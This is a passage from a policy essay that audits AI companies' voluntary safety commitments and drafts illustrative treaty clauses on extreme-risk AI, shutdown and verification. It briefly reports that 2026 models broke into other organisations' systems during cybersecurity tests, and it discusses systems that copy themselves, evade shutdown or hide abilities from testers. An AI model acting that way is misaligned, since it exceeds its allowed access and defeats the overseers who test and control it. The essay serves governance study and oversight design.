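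After Chernobyl, by contrast, governments had two treaties ready to sign within five months. The agent incidents left no one visibly dead or ill, and AI has no counterpart to the IAEA's board. In 1986 most governments also wanted the same thing from the Soviet Union, prompt warning. The same demand now falls first on the United States, where the companies are based. As long as federal reporting remains voluntary, the US government may not learn of an incident in time to warn China.

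## Whether AI promises without legal force have been kept

Until a treaty exists, a charter works only if people follow it voluntarily. The closest evidence on whether they would is how well AI companies have kept their own promises, several of which researchers have audited. Because the companies wrote or accepted those terms themselves, they should, if anything, keep them better than they would keep a charter written by outsiders.

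### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the Biden administration about testing, security and openness. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the promises until regulations on the same issues came into force, so the promises were temporary, like a charter that awaits a treaty.

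In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no tests based on the original wording. A company passed a test if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the wording required. Two researchers scored each company independently. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

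The average company passed 53 per cent of the tests. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent and Apple worst with 13 per cent, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Results also varied greatly between promises.

| Promise | Example of a test | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| **Marking AI-generated content** | Watermarks or similar marks on images | 92% |
| **Public reporting** | Publishing safety evaluations | 64% |
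| **Research on risks to society** | Protecting children | 55% |
| **Sharing information** | Sharing non-public information with governments | 53% |
| **Testing for dangerous behaviour** | Covering every risk on the agreed list | 35% |
| **Work on society's greatest challenges** | Supporting training for students and workers | 35% |
| **Rewarding outsiders who report flaws** | Including AI systems in existing reward schemes | 34% |
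| **Protecting model weights** | A programme to detect insider threats | 23% |

The highest average is misleading because half the companies made no audio or image models and passed most of those tests automatically. The lowest average, for protecting model weights, is 17 per cent in the paper's summary but 23 per cent in its results. The difference seems to come from Palantir, which has no points in the text but full marks in the detailed scores. On either count, at least ten of the 16 companies showed no evidence of protecting their weights. This matters for extreme risk because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

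A score of zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept a commitment. The companies had promised public reports under just one of the eight commitments, and publishing details of their defences would help thieves. An audit of public documents therefore cannot show whether a company neglected a commitment or kept it without disclosing the evidence.

A good score can be just as misleading. OpenAI and Anthropic both got full marks for testing for dangerous behaviour, but in 2026 models from both companies broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Nobody could have found such cases by reading published policies. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its own systems, Anthropic found three cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs, and Google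 disclosed its cases after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal.

It is also unclear how much the promises changed what companies did. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would have done anyway to sell them. The first seven signatories scored 69 per cent on average and the next eight 45 per cent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices were already closer to the commitments. It is similarly unclear how much declarations by states change what states do.

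### The Seoul safety policies

Companies made a more specific promise at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen of them, and later twenty, agreed to publish a safety policy before the Paris summit in February 2025. Each policy would set thresholds at which a model's risks became intolerable. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below their thresholds.

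This promise is much easier to audit because anyone can check whether a policy exists. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies with such policies that September. By November 2025 at least twelve had published or announced one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories still had none, including all three Chinese ones. This was nine months after the deadline, so at least two-fifths of the signatories missed it.

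One of the three Chinese companies was Zhipu, now called Z.ai, which also signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It still had not published a policy in June 2026, when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its signature on the call is therefore weak evidence of what it will do.

The twelve published policies are weak. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

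The audit measures what the policies contain, against standards that older industries took decades to develop, so these figures do not mean that companies broke four-fifths of their promises. The findings on thresholds are more damaging, because the companies had promised thresholds in Seoul. No company scored even 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words like "severe" and "acceptable" without making them measurable. Most kept their discretion over major steps such as a pause, with phrases like "may consider". On loss of control, they mostly described research they hoped to do. A policy written like this is hard to break, and compliance with it is equally hard to prove.

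The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index grades nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute reports that the highest grade for "existential safety" was a D+. Seven experts set the grades using their own weightings, and the institute campaigns for stricter rules, so another panel might well have graded differently.

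The index is more useful as a record of changed promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. All four also used to ban military uses of their models, but between 2024 and 2026 they gradually reversed those bans and sought defence partnerships. For a peace charter, this is probably the most discouraging fact in any of the audits, because it shows that a company can drop a voluntary ban on military work as soon as it wants defence customers.

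### A pledge to pause, withdrawn

Anthropic's change is the best documented. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the first of these safety policies, set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. The company promised to pause development and deployment if the safeguards were not ready in time. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, the models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high. Second, governments had acted slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company might not be able to achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone, such as security against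 the most capable state hackers.

Williams and Freund report two further arguments in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The first is that if Anthropic paused while others carried on, less careful developers could take the lead. The second is that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

The first of these arguments is a practical example of the assurance game, in which restraint benefits a developer only if others show it too. Under its old policy, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals did not match them. Now it starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Its reasoning is understandable, but if every developer adopted the new rule and none was clearly ahead, each would wait for the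 others to strengthen their safeguards first.

The old pledge was also weaker than it looked. The 2023 version allowed an exception in an "extreme emergency". The second version, of October 2024, widened the exception to cover any case in which a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was easy to get the impression that the company had bound itself. The blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments".

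Anthropic's smaller revisions followed the same pattern. In 2024 the company finished a round of tests three days after its three-month limit, disclosed this, and extended the limit to six months. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter security standard, it exempted more kinds of insider from that standard, according to its list of changes. Each revision may have been justified, and the company said a longer interval would prevent rushed testing. But a company that writes its own rules can change a rule it is about to break, whereas a state usually needs the consent of others to amend a treaty.

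The new version kept the existing safeguards and added public risk reports every three to six months and a list of public safety goals. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably, because they prefer an honest statement of limits to a pledge that nobody would keep. They also note that Anthropic sets the goals and grades its own progress. In October, Anthropic reported that it had met a goal for finding weaknesses in its safeguards almost three months early (Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*).

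On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped the pledge, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that the company would pause the general release of new advanced models. It also postponed training its next model from November to January, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic gives up enough by delaying to make the move a credible signal, but it alone decides how long the delay lasts. Amodei still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

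### The White House Accord and outside evaluators

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It fits on one page. Each company agreed to four layers of control, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) and other accounts set out:

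- technical controls on models during training and use, including measures to stop them hacking other systems;
- an internal team to check that the controls work and to fix problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board to oversee the controls.

Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method. The companies are to work out standards together at regular meetings. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the auditors, though her own firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules on who may carry them out. Wang and colleagues had recommended that any new commitments specify what evidence would count as fulfilment. Unless they do, an auditor could approve a company's controls without the public knowing what the approval meant.

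It is too early to judge the Accord as a whole, but there is some evidence on the promise to admit outside evaluators. Earlier in September Amodei had promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had made the same promise for his company. By 15 October six employees of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had office space at Anthropic and access to its internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

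Those terms are better than the ones first offered. Reuters had reported days earlier that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs the company's approval to publish. Accenture, the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter in which evaluators argued against this kind of commercial tie.

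OpenAI was slower. In October it was still "finalizing contracts" with outside assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. It had just dismissed three employees for mishandling company information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Evaluators who can read internal records and question staff could find what an audit of public documents misses, but only if employees feel safe talking to them.

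### Empty principles or first drafts of law?

Some scholars expected promises like these to fail. The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that AI ethics had copied its principles from medicine without the things that make them work there. Doctors share a basic aim, owe duties to their patients, and have long-established professional norms, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and regulators who can punish them. AI developers had less of each. Luke Munn went further in 2022 and called AI principles useless. He thought they were too contested to apply, isolated in an industry that mostly ignored ethics, and lacking any means of enforcement. He also called them a dangerous distraction because they used up effort that could have gone into something more effective.

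The audits largely support the criticism that these promises are vague. One White House commitment was to "protecting children". Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for this commitment because it works with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material. They came to doubt whether such general promises mean anything. The experiment with the ACM's code of ethics, which found no significant effect, also supports the criticism.

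The related charge, that companies publish principles to ward off regulation, is harder to prove. Trump's praise for the companies' "tremendous self-policing" while others were demanding laws makes the Accord look like an example. But his administration opposed binding rules before anyone signed, so the Accord probably did not displace a federal law. At least one signatory was not content with the Accord. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei called in November for legislation with mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and regulators who could block a model's release.

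The best reply to Munn is that some of the promises have become law. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety policy that meets set criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a policy, and New York's RAISE Act has a similar requirement. Lawmakers could require a document that several companies had already shown they could write. Anthropic claims that its policy and others like it helped inform all three sets of rules. It has an interest in saying so, but Williams and Freund also describe the companies' policies as a foundation for these laws.

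California's law also makes the promise enforceable. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own published policy, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The fine would be trivial for Anthropic, which investors valued at around $1.3 trillion in late November, and a public finding that it had broken its promise might hurt it more.

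A company can avoid the penalty by promising less. Anthropic now keeps a compliance document for its legal duties, separate from its more ambitious voluntary policy. A binding minimum would help, as in the laboratory game on the Paris Agreement. A law that punishes companies for breaking their own policies should also set a minimum for what those policies contain, as the EU's code does.

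## Writing charter clauses that a treaty can use

After Chernobyl, negotiators could reuse whole sentences from older guidelines because those sentences already specified who had to warn whom and about what. Few clauses in the Normandy Charter are that specific. Several groups of researchers have drafted treaties on advanced AI, and comparing their texts with the charter helps show what its clauses lack.

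### Four draft treaties

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is the earliest of the four. It would ban every AI system, civilian or military, trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, and would require states to regulate those above 10²¹. The text is complete down to its official languages, but it has loopholes. It takes effect 60 days after the second ratification, so two small states, such as Malta and Monaco, could bring it into force. It also counts only operations on 32-bit numbers. Developers often train with shorter numbers, which chips process faster, so a company could argue that the limits did not apply to its training.

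The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also sets its limit at 10²⁴ operations. Miotti would ban possession of a larger model, but 50 to 100 such models existed by mid-2025, and people had downloaded many of them. MIRI would therefore allow existing models and ban only modifications that use more than 10²³ operations. New training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

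MIRI's draft also restricts research, because better algorithms would make small training runs as dangerous as large ones are now. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025), one of the draft's authors, called this a weak point because a research ban is hard to verify. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) has since listed 28 possible ways to do it, but inspectors can still verify limits on chips much more easily than limits on research.

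An easier flaw to fix is that inspections of suspected secret sites require consensus in an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of its own territory. The MIRI draft partly compensates by having both countries run their own intelligence efforts and giving them access to all the data that the treaty's technical body collects.

*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) follows the model of the ozone treaties, with a general convention and separate protocols. Its safety protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers. States would leave the safest systems alone, license the next tier, allow riskier ones only in a joint international laboratory, and ban the riskiest. The tiers have no numerical thresholds. A council of governments would decide how much risk to accept, and scientists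 would assess which systems exceeded it.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which would interfere least with current development. Public AI safety institutes would set a compute threshold and audit the models above it during training. If they found an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty would therefore depend on institutes in rival countries agreeing on whether a model's risk is unacceptable.

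| Draft | What it bans | Threshold | How others check compliance | Conditions for taking effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Miotti** | Systems above the limit; human-level AI at any size | 10²⁴ operations; regulation from 10²¹ | States report their own hardware; talks on inspections and an agency follow later | 60 days after the second ratification |
| **MIRI draft** | Superintelligence; training above the limit; some research | 10²⁴ operations; approval needed from 10²² | Chip registers, resident inspectors, inspections of suspected sites | Viable only with the United States and China; parties declare their chips within 120 days of entry into force |
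| **Cass-Beggs and colleagues** | Systems that pose an unacceptable risk | Four tiers of risk, without figures | An international agency with access to AI facilities | A core group of states first, the rest later |
| **Scholefield and colleagues** | Further development of a model that fails its audit | A compute figure chosen by the institutes | Audits, chip tracking, reports by cloud companies, inspections | Effective only with the United States and China |

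### Article 6 as a treaty article

Article 6 of the Normandy Charter bans AI systems that could create an extreme, irreversible or global-scale risk. The version below is illustrative, and negotiators would have to settle every figure in it.

> **Extreme-risk AI systems (illustrative)**
>
> 1. *Definition.* An extreme-risk system is an AI system that, in the tests described in Annex A, either (a) raises by at least 10 percentage points the share of people without specialist training who can complete the critical steps in making a weapon of mass destruction, using harmless substitutes; or (b) without human authorisation, copies itself to other computers or evades shutdown.
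>
> 2. *Threshold.* Developers shall test every system trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, counting later modifications, and any smaller system that the Technical Body designates. They shall test at regular intervals during training and again before release. If the results are inconclusive, training shall stop until the Technical Body allows it to resume.
>
> 3. *Duty of states.* No Party shall develop, keep or use an extreme-risk system for civilian or military purposes. Each Party shall prevent all persons and companies under its jurisdiction or control from doing so.
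>
> 4. *Verification.* Each Party shall declare every site with more computing capacity than 1,000 H100 chips, announce each covered training run 30 days ahead, and give the Technical Body's inspectors access to the site and the test results. Any Party may request the inspection of an undeclared site. The inspection shall begin within 24 hours unless three-quarters of the Council vote against it.
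>
> 5. *Emergency.* A Party that learns of an extreme-risk system under its jurisdiction shall have it stopped at once. Within 24 hours it shall tell all other Parties where the system is, what it has done and what measures the Party has taken. The head of the Technical Body may suspend similar training everywhere for 30 days. Only the Council may extend the suspension.
>
> 6. *Review.* The Parties shall review the threshold and the tests every year. Changes proposed by the Technical Body shall take effect after 90 days unless one-third of the Parties object.

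Each paragraph settles something that the charter left open, and in each case somebody would probably object.

| Choice | Normandy Charter | Illustrative article | Likely objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Definition** | Four broad examples | Two abilities that a test can detect | States that fear foreign technology companies would want to keep the example about concentrated power |
| **Threshold** | A future classification with no assigned author | 10²⁶ operations, followed by tests | MIRI would find the figure far too high; developers would object to stopping after an inconclusive test |
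| **Duty-bearer** | Designers, developers and operators | States, which must control their companies | Armed forces would seek an exemption |
| **Verification** | A possible oversight body without stated powers | Declarations and inspections | The United States and China would both want to protect military sites and trade secrets |
| **Emergency** | A general duty to suspend or act "without delay" | A 24-hour warning and a 30-day suspension | Washington would resist an international official who could halt American companies |
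| **Review** | None | Annual, without new ratifications | Parliaments would dislike duties that change after they have approved them |

The illustrative article leaves out the charter's examples of critical power over infrastructure and systemic harm to societies because no laboratory test could detect either. Cass-Beggs and colleagues would address concentrated power in a separate protocol, which seems a better place for it.

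The duty falls on states, as in any treaty. Scher points out that governments own nuclear weapons, whereas private companies build most advanced AI. Paragraph 3 therefore requires each state to regulate its companies, as the United States did in 1998 when Congress passed a law to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. Cass-Beggs and colleagues similarly propose that "No state shall allow in its sphere of effective control" the development or use of a system that poses an unacceptable risk. The charter's liability rules could remain as one way for a state to fulfil this duty.

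The threshold also affects how easily a state could cheat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals for AI agreements, reports that satellites reliably detect data centres with more than about 10,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, but might miss smaller ones. Under the MIRI draft's assumptions, 16 of these chips would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a hidden site with 10,000 could do it in little more than a day but would need almost four months to reach 10²⁶. A site with 1,000 chips, just small enough to escape declaration under paragraph 4, would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶, unless its owner linked it to others.

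A low limit would catch more of the dangerous systems, but a state could break it before anyone noticed. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as thresholds fall, finding hidden chips becomes infeasible before the other parts of enforcement do. New chips are easier to track than existing ones because so few factories make them. The research group Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million existing leading AI chips to the companies that own them.

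The reversed vote in paragraph 4 comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, where three-quarters of the executive council must vote against a challenge inspection to stop it. This prevents a suspected state from blocking an inspection alone. But no state requested such an inspection in that convention's first 25 years, probably because accusing another state harms diplomatic relations, so routine access to declared sites would matter more.

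The illustrative article's greatest weakness is that developers can test a system only after it exists. A system able to evade shutdown might do so during training, or conceal the ability from its testers. MIRI would also prefer to limit capabilities, but it chose a cap on computation because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it.

### A shutdown clause

A treaty version of the emergency shutdown in Article 2 would have to settle who gives the order, how fast the system must stop and what happens to copies. It could be short:

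> **Emergency shutdown (illustrative)**
>
> Each Party shall ensure that the operator of every system covered by Annex A can stop all copies under its control within one hour and demonstrates this to inspectors twice a year. The Party on whose territory the computers are located (the "host Party") shall order the shutdown. If another Party requests a shutdown, the host Party shall comply or give its reasons for refusing within 24 hours. No Party shall allow anyone to publish the weights of a covered system that has not passed the tests.

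Miotti similarly proposes that states regularly test plans to halt a training run or withdraw online access to a model. The MIRI draft goes further and would let the executive council disable chips remotely if it could not verify compliance. The United States is unlikely to let a council that includes China switch off American data centres, and hackers might take over the mechanism. An order from the host state avoids both problems, but it would not help if the host state itself refused to stop.

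Developers who publish their models would oppose the last sentence, since it could delay or prevent a release. But without it, the clause would cover only copies the operator can still reach. The illustrative version also leaves out the charter's requirement that people "understand" the system, because no inspector could certify that they do.

### How much to cover

The Normandy Charter also regulates healthcare, the environment and surveillance. A broad text can attract more supporters, especially governments that care more about access to AI than about losing control of it. Scholefield and colleagues consider sharing the benefits of AI one of the most promising incentives for joining an agreement. A charter that dealt only with catastrophe would offer little to a country with no advanced AI developers.

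But each additional subject gives some government another reason to refuse. The treaty against cloning babies, for example, failed because of a dispute over research on embryos. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want a broad convention, but they would still negotiate the safety protocol early, partly because states may agree more easily on avoiding mass deaths than on other questions.

A useful test of whether a clause needs a treaty is whether one country's restraint depends on another's. France can require a doctor to supervise medical AI whatever China does, so Article 3 hardly needs a worldwide treaty. But France can do much less alone about a system that might escape from a foreign laboratory. The charter can stay broad as a statement of values, as long as negotiators can use Article 6 separately.

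### Bans or safeguards

In a study of precedents for a treaty on autonomous weapons, Human Rights Watch argues that clear prohibitions are easier to monitor and enforce, and that they stigmatise a weapon, which can influence states outside the treaty. MIRI argues for a ban on the grounds that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, so no set of safeguards would be enough. In a 2026 conference version of the MIRI proposal, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, inspections might leak secrets, and the controls could create some risk of authoritarian rule.

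Safeguards cost less and let beneficial work continue, so more governments might accept them, but they depend on tests that are not yet reliable. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes in a question's wording can considerably change a model's results, and the UK's AI Security Institute has acknowledged that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

The rule for inconclusive tests, such as Anthropic's in biology, may therefore matter more than the choice between a ban and safeguards. If training may continue after an inconclusive test, someone must prove danger to stop it, but if training must pause, the developer must prove safety to resume. The illustrative article requires a pause, which suits irreversible harm but could halt training of a harmless model for months.

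The two approaches can be combined. Human Rights Watch proposes a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force, bans on weapons that can never be used with such control, and specific duties for other weapons. The general duty helps to close loopholes in the detailed rules. The charter's statement that humanity must remain in control of AI "under all circumstances" could serve the same purpose in an AI treaty, although it is far too vague to stand alone.

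### Fixed figures or adjustable standards

A precise figure prevents arguments over what a treaty means. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and an explosion of that size is as powerful now as it was then. An AI threshold becomes outdated much faster because algorithms improve. MIRI's proposed limit for unmonitored groups of chips rose from about eight H100s, as Scher described it in August 2025, to 16 in the draft published that November.

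A treaty needs a way to change its numerical limits without a new round of ratifications. Miotti proposes that the parties review his main limit every year, and some researchers want reviews every couple of months. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the executive council approves it. Such powers can be opposed on democratic as well as national grounds, because officials could later tighten the limits that a parliament had ratified.

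*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives another reason for frequent reviews. In its model of a pause between two countries, computing power keeps growing, so a secret project takes less and less time to reach the level at which the leaders stopped, and the other side has less time to respond. In one example, cooperation remains possible for about 19 months, or almost 32 if monitoring costs half as much. The figures depend on the assumptions, but a review after five years would come too late in this model.

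The 1991 START nuclear treaty had a 15-year term, which the parties could agree to extend by five years, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. For AI, the best compromise is probably to put figures in an annex that experts can update, and the prohibition and the limits on the experts' powers in the treaty itself.

### "Peace" in a legal text

Almost every government says it wants peace, so states that disagree about AI can unite around the word. But it is easy to endorse, and governments mean different things by it. The charter's wider sense of peace includes justice, and most Western governments voted against a UN declaration on the right to peace. A nuclear power may also argue that its weapons keep the peace and that military AI does too.

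Treaties more often protect "peaceful purposes". The Biological Weapons Convention gives its parties the right to exchange equipment and knowledge for purposes such as preventing disease. A similar clause could turn Article 9 of the charter, on peaceful innovation and sharing technology, into a concrete benefit for countries that accept the ban. Even the word "peaceful" is open to dispute. In space law, the United States has long interpreted it as non-aggressive, which allows military satellites, whereas the Soviet Union argued that it meant non-military.

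An exemption for peaceful purposes would defeat a ban on models that evade shutdown, because such a model is dangerous whether its developer wanted a weapon or a medical assistant. References to peace belong in the preamble and in the clauses on sharing benefits.

### Sponsor, forum and deadline

Companies that sign the charter could start running the tests in the annex immediately, without waiting for a government, and AI researchers who sign can give it technical credibility. But only states can start treaty negotiations. A sponsoring state would bring diplomats and a negotiating position, but also its own interests. France, for example, might try to weaken clauses that would hold back Mistral. The drafters could collect private support for the whole charter and ask governments to endorse only Article 6 as a basis for talks.

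The choice of forum helps determine who participates. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI excludes military uses, and any party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons can block a decision there. Talks between the United States and China would include the two most important states but leave out everyone else who bears the risk. MIRI proposes putting those two in charge at first, while Cass-Beggs and colleagues want decisions on global risks to be globally representative. A small group could negotiate the prohibition and then take it to the General Assembly.

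A deadline makes it harder for governments to let the subject drift, though it can also produce a weak text, or an embarrassing failure if they miss it. The START treaty took nine years of intermittent talks. A deadline for deciding on a mandate is more realistic than one for finishing a treaty. The charter's final clause could end like this:

> The signatories ask the Government of France to invite the states that host leading AI developers to meet by 30 September 2027 to decide whether to negotiate a treaty based on Article 6 and, if so, in which forum and by what date.

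The negotiators would then have to decide which countries must ratify the treaty before it takes effect. If they required the United States and China to ratify, as the space treaty required the superpowers to, neither country would have to accept limits alone, but either could keep the treaty from ever taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states and is still not in force. Negotiators could get around this by letting the treaty's technical body and incident warnings start once any ten states have ratified, and making the ban itself binding only once both powers have.
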